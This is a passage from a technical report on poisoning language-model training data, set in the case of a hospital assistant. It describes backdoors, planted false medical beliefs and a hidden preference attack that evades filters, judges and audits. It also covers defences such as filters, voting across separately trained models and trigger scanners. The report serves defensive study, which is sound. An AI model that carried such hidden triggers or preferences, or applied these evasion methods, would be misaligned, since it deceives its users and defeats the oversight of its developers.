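Rando and Tramèr also ran the final stage of training twice over the same data, with 3% of it poisoned. This exposed the model to poisoned requests more times in total than a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. They infer that the poisoned share matters more than the absolute number. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second pass repeated the same requests instead of adding new ones. A more direct test, which they did not run, would hold the number of poisoned ratings fixed while adding clean ones.

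The paper suggests that poisoning 5% of the ratings may be impractical for an attacker. That may be true when the developer has a large paid workforce, but at a hospital that collects 2,000 ratings a month, 100 dishonest ratings would be enough to reach 5%. The experiment also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that both stages of training used the same requests, so the hospital can't rely on 5% as a threshold.

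*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments that added gibberish or abrupt switches into French to pretraining data. A model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and on how far training had progressed. A poisoning threshold measured at the end of one training run, whether a count or a share, may therefore be wrong for another.

### Poisoned medical text

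In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports. The 2,000 articles they needed cost five dollars to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A hospital that chose its model by these scores would therefore not detect the poisoning.

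TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that at the same level of poisoning, over 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate for comparison. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. For the hospital, a problem could therefore appear outside the subject an attacker chose.

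The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. That estimate keeps the poisoned share of the training data fixed at 0.001%. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied here, closer to 2,000 articles might be enough, though nobody has shown that false medical claims behave like a gibberish backdoor. The share may matter more for false claims than for backdoors, because the web contains a great deal of correct information about vaccines that contradicts the false articles, while ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a secret trigger. Writing the articles is cheap in either case, but getting a developer to collect them is harder.

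### What survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model to users, developers usually fine-tune it on sample conversations. They then usually train it on people's preferences between answers. One way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Either step could weaken behaviour that an attacker planted during pretraining.

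Zhang and colleagues put poisoned models through both steps. They had trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

- The denial-of-service backdoor produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the models' output was no more likely to be gibberish than a clean model's.
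- A second backdoor made models repeat the text they had been given, which could include private information. In models with more than a billion parameters, it exposed more text than a handwritten attack exposed in clean models.
- The planted beliefs and preferences also persisted.

A jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but it often made their answers incoherent rather than harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training to learn such a complex pattern. This failure is only limited reassurance, because a more capable model might learn it.

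Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the denial-of-service attack. The attack still persisted at 0.001% of tokens, or about one million, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. These results fit those of Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with 100 documents (about 170,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000). But every model in Zhang and colleagues' study was trained on the same number of tokens, 100 billion, so their results can't separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from that of its absolute amount.

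Souly and colleagues ran only a small, simulated version of post-training. They trained their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which cut the attack success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. This training came close to targeting the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well.

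Fine-tuning may weaken preferences instilled by poisoning more than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison in the form of public discussion posts that favoured one of two names. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank this gap from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. If this trend continued, large assistants would retain little of it, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to show whether they would.

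Souly and colleagues cite other research, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. Those researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data, which few outsiders could do. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning, in models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. These experiments differ in model, behaviour and training method, so they don't isolate the effect of model size.

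Poisoning can do more harm when an assistant can act, for instance by running commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues tested only the text that models produce. It examines whether poison in pretraining data can make such an assistant carry out a planted action after all its later training. It concentrates on pretraining because anyone who publishes on the web may be able to poison that stage, while poisoning a later one takes access that ordinary web users lack.

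The largest model that any of these studies pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues, who trained it, did not give it realistic post-training. The table lists amounts of poisoned data that worked in particular experiments. Smaller amounts might also work, except where researchers tried them and the attack failed.

| Attacker's goal | Poison that worked | Model tested | What remains untested |
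|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Wrong labels on 20% of 8,000 digit images, for a loss of 7 percentage points | Logistic regression (Khan and Abusaqer) | Language models, and labels that the attacker selects rather than flips at random |
| Cause one chosen error | About 100 fine-tuning examples | T5 (Wan and colleagues) | Current assistants |
| Plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining | 250 documents; 100 failed | 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | Larger models and realistic post-training |
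| Plant a language-switching backdoor in fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | More complex behaviours |
| Plant a jailbreak backdoor through ratings | About 5% of ratings, or 2,100 conversations | Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (Rando and Tramèr) | The same number of poisoned ratings among more clean ones |
| Spread a false belief or preference that survives post-training | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | About 600 million to 7 billion parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | Smaller amounts in the same models, and larger models |
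| Spread medical misinformation | 2,000 articles, or 0.001% of 100 billion tokens | Language models trained for the study (Alber and colleagues) | Whether 2,000 articles are enough in a much larger dataset |

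## Filtering training data and limiting the influence of each sample

Filters check the training examples themselves, because knowing who supplied an example isn't enough to establish that it is safe to learn from. A typical filter scores each example for how suspicious it looks, and the team removes or reviews those above a threshold. Another approach is to assume that some poisoned samples will get through and limit how much any single sample can change the model's answers.

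### Comparing word frequencies

An attacker who repeats a trigger across many poisoned samples makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe a simple filter that looks for such words by comparing the suspect dataset with a reference dataset:

1. For each word, divide its share of all words in the suspect dataset by its share in the reference dataset.
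2. Run the filter on other clean data and choose a threshold at which it flags no more than 5% of the samples.
3. Remove every suspect sample that contains a word above the threshold.

If a made-up word appears in 250 of the hospital's examples and nowhere in the reference dataset, its ratio will be very large. When Draganov and colleagues tested the filter on a backdoor dataset with an out-of-place trigger, it caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones.

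Filtering works less well when the trigger is a word that belongs in the text. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) built an attack in which the name of a common symptom pushes a diagnostic model towards a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Such words are common in medical records, so the trigger's frequency may not look unusual.

Afane and colleagues developed a filter that measures how strongly each word affects the label. They train a temporary model on part of the data and take the examples with the suspected label. They then delete one word at a time and record how far the model's score for that label falls. After averaging these drops for each word, they remove the examples that contain the most influential words. The filter added 19% to 32% to fine-tuning time. They report that it detected their medical attacks and preserved accuracy on clean inputs.

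The filter works only if the user specifies which label to examine. It also flags a fixed percentage of words, so it removes some examples even from clean data. In a set of diagnoses, the most influential words may well be the names of real symptoms.

### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it computes an answer. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned samples can be distinguishable in these representations even when they aren't in the raw data. They attribute this to training, which amplifies a trigger because it so reliably predicts the attacker's label.

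The spectral signatures method uses this separation to find poisoned samples:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations.
3. Compute the average representation and subtract it from each one.
4. Put the results in a matrix, one row per example, and use singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the examples vary most.
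5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new model on what remains.

If R(x) is an example's representation, R̄ is the average and v is the direction from step 4 (a vector of length one), the score is:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and 100 examples share a label. The 90 clean examples are close to (2, 1) and the ten poisoned ones are close to (2, 6), so the average is about (2, 1.5). The examples vary most in the second number. A typical clean example is 0.5 from the average and scores 0.25, while a typical poisoned one is 4.5 away and scores about 20. If the poisoned examples were close to (2, 1.2) instead, ordinary variation among the clean examples could easily hide them. The direction found in step 4 might then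 reflect a harmless difference, such as text length.

Attackers can aim for this kind of overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters made detection easier by specifying which class was poisoned and setting the filter to flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. In most of the tests, the filter still found none of the poisoned images.

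A team must also decide how many examples to remove without knowing how many are poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that most defences for regression models, which predict a number, assume the poisoned share is known. A wrong estimate of that share can harm the model even when no data is poisoned. In some of their tests, a defended model performed worse than an undefended one.

### Judging and rewriting with a language model

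A language model can read training examples and flag suspicious ones, which helps when no single word reveals the attack. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the model reads up to 1,000 examples, describes any suspicious themes, and then checks every example in the dataset against that description. This caught all the samples with the out-of-place trigger but also flagged 6% of the clean ones.

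The researchers also gave the judge a full description of each attack. It then caught every poisoned sample in four more datasets and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean ones:

- One dataset used facts about Hitler to make a model adopt his persona. The word-frequency filter caught all of these samples too.
- Another attack worked through examples about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter caught none of them.
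- The other two datasets concealed the answers to multiple-choice questions in the wording of harmless replies. The researchers did not report a word-frequency test for these.

A defender who hasn't identified the attack can't give the judge such a description, so these results show what the judge can do under unusually good conditions.

Paraphrasing keeps every example but has another model rewrite the answer to try to remove patterns that depend on exact wording. The rewriting can damage good data. One example in the *Phantom Transfer* dataset asked for one of four fixed labels, and the paraphrase replaced the correct label with a phrase that wasn't among them. The hospital would have to check that rewriting hadn't changed a dose. This version of paraphrasing also leaves the questions unchanged, so it doesn't remove triggers in them.

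### Comparing with a small verified set

Some filters compare suspect data with examples that an expert has confirmed to be clean, but mistakes in this set can ruin the filter. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance. Such mistakes are likely, because professional annotators in the same research missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered content.

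Han and colleagues use verified poisoned samples as well as clean ones to score suspect images. They first train a model on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. They then compare each suspect image with the verified samples and give the most similar ones the most weight. The poison score is the poisoned samples' share of the total weight. If a poisoned sample has a weight of 8 and two clean ones have a weight of 1 each, the score is 0.8.

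The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a public dataset with 50,000 small training images, 500 of which they poisoned. Against three attacks that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting. It discarded less than 2% of the data and reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less.

These experiments used only images. The method also needs confirmed poisoned samples, so a hospital that has never found any can't fill the poisoned half of the verified set. After an incident, the samples investigators confirm could help the hospital find others from the same attack, though they may not help much against a different one.

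### What a good detection rate leaves behind

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned samples among the hospital's 50,000 examples. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The table compares this with the same filter applied to a billion web documents. Both cases have 250 poisoned samples because Souly and colleagues found that this many could create a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

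| | Hospital's examples | Web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 1 billion |
| Poisoned samples removed | 225 | 225 |
| Clean samples removed | About 2,490 | About 50 million |
| Poisoned samples left | 25 | 25 |
| Poisoned share of what the filter flags | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 222,000 |

The hospital could review everything the filter flags, since about 2,715 examples at two minutes each would take roughly 90 hours. Reviewing the web documents would take more than 400 years of full-time work even at one minute each, so the developer would have to delete them unread.

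Losing 5% of the clean data may be acceptable, but the losses may be uneven. In *Phantom Transfer*, the word-frequency filter tended to flag examples that contained computer code. At the hospital, a filter might remove most of the few examples about a rare drug because the drug's name is unusual.

The 25 poisoned samples that remain could still be enough for the attack to work. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results predicts an attack success rate of about 86% with 250 poisoned samples among 50,000, and about 67% with 25. The formula describes one backdoor in one model, but it shows why removing 90% of the poisoned samples may reduce the risk by less than 90%.

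A second filter with the same detection rate would leave two or three poisoned samples if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated. It would probably leave more, because samples that look normal to one filter often look normal to another.

### A preference that survived eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues designed an attack that leaves very little for a filter to find. They had a language model, the teacher, answer general questions from a dataset of 52,000 examples, with instructions to be concise and to admire one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the subject. A judge rated each remaining answer three times, and they removed any in which it found the slightest favourable sentiment.

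The remaining data looked like terse answers to ordinary questions about grammar, arithmetic and code. The researchers fine-tuned four models on these answers, including a fresh copy of the teacher, and asked each 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. Models trained on clean answers named the chosen subject 0.25% of the time on average, compared with 51% for models trained on poisoned answers from the teacher Gemma-3.

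The table gives the attack success rate with and without each defence. The researchers tested the first six defences on all four models and the other five only on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the undefended rate was higher. Each figure is an average over the four subjects.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of samples | 51% | 56% |
| Word frequency | 51% | 52% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version of the same dataset as the reference | 51% | 53% |
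| Language-model judge | 51% | 53% |
| Judge told how the attack worked | 51% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 51% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 63% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 63% | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 63% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on samples from the attack | 63% | 32% |

Random removal is a control rather than a serious defence, so the attack survived ten serious defences. The control also gives a rough idea of the noise, since discarding a random tenth of the samples should not strengthen an attack, yet the rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers trained each combination of model, subject and defence only once, so differences of that size mean little.

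Like spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and isolation forest look for unusual groups or outliers in representations. The classifier had an unrealistic advantage because it had learned from samples of the same four attacks it was tested against. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left attack success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three subjects.

The word-frequency filters and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned samples, similar to their false positive rates on clean data. In the main experiments, every answer came from the biased teacher, so all the samples left after filtering were poisoned.

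Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations between subjects and writing styles during pretraining. A teacher's slight preferences in wording could then point another model towards the same subject. This would explain why the attack works between unrelated models and often survives paraphrasing, but they have not identified the features responsible. In another experiment, they pushed the teacher towards a subject by altering its internal activity. The resulting answers expressed the preference openly but usually passed it on less effectively than the filtered answers did.

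#### Audits after training

The researchers also tested whether auditors could detect the preference in the finished models. They asked the models directly about their loyalties and favourite things, and had a GPT-5 judge decide whether something was wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned models in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%. It identified the problem much less reliably, mentioning Reagan, the subject of the preference, in at most 40% of its explanations for any model.

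Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model questions another, did little to distinguish poisoned models from a clean one. Its average score for behaviour that needed attention was 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for the poisoned models and 6.4 for the clean one.

The researchers then made a backdoor version in which a mention of Reagan triggers a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training samples were poisoned. The backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the fully informed judge, and direct questioning became far less useful. The judge flagged the four backdoored models in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of evaluations, compared with 10% for the clean model, and never correctly identified the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it by chance, so scanners for trained models try to find it in other ways.

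#### How much poison the attack needs

An attacker would rarely control an entire dataset, and this attack's success depends on the share of samples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, where the number of poisoned samples mattered most. Success also depended on how open-ended the questions were. The model named the subject more than half the time with 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended ones.

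The researchers tested only datasets of short answers and did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which the hospital might use for its monthly retraining.

An entire dataset could plausibly be poisoned when one language model writes all the training answers. Suppose a hospital hires a contractor to correct the wording of 50,000 examples written by its staff. If the contractor's employees run them all through the same model, any hidden preference in that model could reach every example. The hospital should ask the contractor which tools it uses, and keep the original text so that it can train on that instead.

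Adding trusted clean examples can weaken this attack. But Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can make some backdoors more reliable, so adding them isn't a safe general remedy.

### Training on shards and taking a vote

Partition-and-vote training limits the influence of poisoned samples without requiring the team to find them. The team divides its data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on each question, and the system returns the most common answer. A poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on its shard.

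Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea to prove a bound for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They assign each sample to a shard using a number computed only from that sample, so adding or removing other samples cannot change its shard. They also make training repeatable by sorting the samples and fixing the random choices. Without these steps, one poisoned sample might indirectly change several models.

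The proof assumes the worst, that one poisoned sample gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two. The number of added or deleted samples that an answer can withstand is therefore:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose the hospital divides its 50,000 examples into 250 shards and trains a classifier on each. For one question, 180 classifiers vote for one answer and 70 for another. The gap is 110, and each changed vote narrows it by two, so 55 changed votes would produce a tie at 125 each. The result can therefore withstand 55 changed votes if the rule for breaking ties favours the original winner, and 54 if it doesn't.

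This guarantee covers about 55 planted or deleted samples, but it may cover fewer altered ones. If a sample's content determines its shard, altering the sample may move it to another shard. That can change two votes, so the guarantee covers only about 27 alterations. If the hospital instead assigns shards by a record number that the attacker can't change, each alteration affects only one shard, and the guarantee still covers about 55.

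The guarantee also applies when the poison is already in the data. If no more than 54 of the 50,000 examples were planted, removing them all would leave this answer unchanged. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, provided the attacker needs poisoned training data for the trigger to work. The guarantee doesn't mean the answer is correct, because most of the models can also learn the same mistake from clean data. It is also separate for each question, and a vote of 126 to 124 would withstand almost no poisoning.

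Without filtering, the 250 poisoned samples from the earlier example would far exceed the limit of 55. The filter removes 225 of them, which leaves 25, within the limit. The combined protection of the filter and the limit is only as reliable as the filter's detection rate, which is an unproven estimate.

#### The cost of small shards

With 250 shards, each model learns from only 200 examples. Using 50 shards would give each model 1,000 examples and probably improve its answers, but even a unanimous vote would then withstand at most 25 changes.

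This trade-off is more severe when the task requires more data. On MNIST, an easy-to-classify set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. On the harder CIFAR-10, they could guarantee it against nine. CIFAR-10 has as many training images as the hospital has examples, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its own guarantees would reach 55.

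The guarantees are larger when an attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled data while using only the labels in its own shard. This way, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half the test images against more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. The method could suit a hospital that trusts its text but not the contractor who labels it.

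Researchers have since refined partition-and-vote, for example in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that bound when it uses the most data-efficient training method. Differential privacy provides another bound on poisoning.

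#### Extending the guarantee to generated text

An assistant writes one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow. If an attacker changes an early token, a guarantee for a later one no longer applies, because it holds only when the earlier text is unchanged. An assistant also has far too many possible answers to list in advance.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use two kinds of guarantee against data poisoning. Stability means the attacker cannot change the generated text at all, while validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Validity is often more useful, since even a harmless change of wording breaks stability.

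Suppose 180 of the hospital's 250 models choose the correct dose as the next token, 70 choose a harmless alternative and none choose a dangerous dose. An attacker who wants to change the token in any way needs to move about 55 votes from the correct dose to the harmless alternative. Making the dangerous dose win is harder because it starts with no votes. The attacker has to move 91 votes to it from the correct dose, which leaves the correct dose with 89.

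Ghitu and Wicker report validity guarantees for an assistant's calls to external tools when an attacker has changed up to 0.5% of the training data. For the hospital, 0.5% would be 250 examples, although its own data might not support such a strong guarantee. In a separate test with actual backdoor attacks, dividing the data and combining the models' votes reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. When the researchers trained on people's preferences between answers, they could guarantee stability for eight tokens, only a few words.

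The main computational burden comes after training, because many models have to run for every answer, which causes a delay. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker describe the delay as an open challenge.

The hospital could more easily use this method for a small classifier that sends questions about drugs to a pharmacist before the assistant answers, because running 250 small classifiers takes much less computation than running 250 assistants. When the vote is too close for a useful guarantee, the hospital can send the question to the pharmacist anyway.

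## Testing a finished model for backdoors

Filtering and voting both require the training data, which the hospital does not have for the open-weight model it downloaded, so it can only test the finished model. How much a test can find depends on the tester's access to the model, whether there is a clean model for comparison, and whether the tester knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

### What the tester has to work with

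A tester with access only to a model's interface can send inputs and read the answers. Direct questioning of this kind did little to expose the backdoored models in the *Phantom Transfer* audits. A tester with the weights can also record activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and compare the weights with those of another model.

Such comparisons work best with a clean reference, ideally the same model without the backdoor. Comparing the hospital's fine-tuned assistant with the model it downloaded may expose a backdoor that came from the hospital's own 50,000 examples. It wouldn't expose one that was already in the download, because both models would contain it.

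A tester who knows what harm a backdoor might cause can test for it directly. For example, a hospital worried about wrong doses can count how often an input causes them. Otherwise, the tester has to look for anything unusual, and a large model does many unusual things that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that a realistic tester has the weights and a behaviour of concern, but no training data, no clean reference and no certainty that anything is wrong. Other methods assume more or less than this:

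| Method | Access | Clean reference | Behaviour known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a list of candidate triggers | Answers only | Not needed | Yes |
| Search with gradients | Weights | Not needed | Yes |
| Sample memorised text and score it | Weights | Not needed | Only its general type |
| Match activations | Weights | A public model assumed to be clean | No |
| Read changes in the weights | Weights | The original model and several clean fine-tuned versions | No |

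### Searching for an input that produces the behaviour

A gradient-based search builds a trigger piece by piece:

1. Write the opening words of an answer that would show the bad behaviour, such as agreement to a harmful request.
2. Add a few arbitrary tokens to a test question.
3. Use the weights to estimate which replacement tokens would make that opening more likely.
4. Try a batch of replacements, keep the best, and repeat.

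A search for planted triggers has no way to separate them from jailbreaks, which work on clean models too. Hughes and colleagues tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively in general or about one person. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger and kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

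A much cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. They say the method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

However, the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training, so the test shows that a tester could recognise the trigger, but not that a tester could find it. The trigger's first-place ranking also means little in some cases. In one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label too. In another model, 344 candidates outranked the trigger.

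Trying every candidate also takes a lot of computation. Testing each of 24,000 tokens with each of 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers per model. If the trigger is two tokens from the same list, there are 576 million ordered pairs to try.

Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false leads by measuring how strongly each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and the behaviour of concern. Planted triggers usually weakened this link much more than jailbreaks did. The measurement requires the weights, so a tester who can only query the model through an interface can't use it.

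#### Triggers that are not one exact phrase

Testers can sometimes set off a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In one of the collections Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger was a set of phrases for one American president, but the names of other prominent politicians set off the same backdoor up to 97% of the time.

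A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style, a sentence structure or a set of separate words that must all be present, as *Lethe* (2025) describes. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger. The hospital would have to test its model both before and after fine-tuning, since a scan of the download could not reveal behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning.

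### Sampling text the model has memorised

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, which is normally a privacy problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned it into a way to look for poison. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. Poisoned training examples often appear in the output.
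2. Group similar outputs and extract the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Test whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three effects of a trigger. In the backdoored models, the rest of the prompt had little connection to the trigger in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model's next tokens also became more predictable, and its usual answer became unlikely. For backdoors that produce a fixed answer, the score is:

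score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the unpredictability of the answer, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat one token. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

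The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In three of the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the scoring step ranked a fragment of the planted sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

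These results come from a favourable setting. All 41 models had the same trigger, and where the researchers did the poisoning themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Such heavy repetition makes memorisation more likely. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining using 250 documents among millions, and nobody has shown that this scanner would find them.

Step 4 also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. To find backdoors that produce a fixed answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions with one another and flagged any candidate that made them much more alike. For code, they flagged any candidate that at least doubled the share of insecure programs. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that changed the dose of one drug, so the hospital would need its own test, such as checking doses against the group's guidelines.

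The scanner may also work less well when the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on one of their own backdoors, which all had triggers of this kind, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. By contrast, when Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled their own models with the fixed hostile answer, the fixed trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model. Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors also used far fewer triggered examples, about 5% of the training data, which may explain part of the difference. Weak memorisation matters because the scanner's later steps can only choose among texts that the sampling produces.

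Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner needs the model files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Comparing activations

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for inputs that a suspect model processes differently from a clean one. It doesn't require a clean copy of the same model:

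1. Choose a public model that seems clean, which may come from a different developer.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its activations.
3. Fine-tune the public model until its activations on those prompts closely match.
4. Run a wider range of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations differ.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal processing without the backdoor. In one test, where the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the two models differed by 204 standard deviations more on prompts with the trigger than on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, the increase was less than four standard deviations.

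A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs the wider set to include prompts related to it. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how well the method placed relevant groups in the top ten, with 1 being a perfect ranking. For eight backdoors, the scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large set would contain some. The hospital's own questions might not include anything close to an attacker's trigger.

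The public model must also be clean. If both developers collected the same poisoned web pages, both models could contain the backdoor, and the comparison might show little difference.

An attacker can try to keep a backdoored model's activations normal. Haselhorst and colleagues trained models to resemble the public model on selected inputs, and report that this could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original on clean inputs, which should make detectors that look for changes on those inputs less effective. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs with an 8-billion-parameter model that this training badly damaged. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked only about 9% of the time.

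Some detection scores are limited by the rule used to measure them. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) looked for features, or patterns in activations, that separated triggered inputs from clean ones in a model with 360 million parameters. The best feature flagged a quarter of the triggered inputs and no clean ones. No feature could have flagged more of the 500 triggered inputs, because the rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of all 2,500 inputs, or 125. Choosing the best feature also required inputs already labelled as triggered or clean, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

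### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model may be risky if it can act on other systems. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that examines how fine-tuning changed the model's weights, without running the model. The tester needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it.

1. Subtract a clean model's weights from the suspect's.
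2. Run the original model to find the numbers that represent each vocabulary token when it reaches each early layer. (A layer is one stage of the model's processing.)
3. For each token, calculate how strongly the change in weights acts on that representation.
4. Compare the result with the same calculation for pairs of clean models.
5. Take each token's highest score from any of the layers and report the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

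Step 4 matters because ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. If σ is a token's result for the suspect, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation for the clean pairs, its score is:

z = (σ − μ) / s

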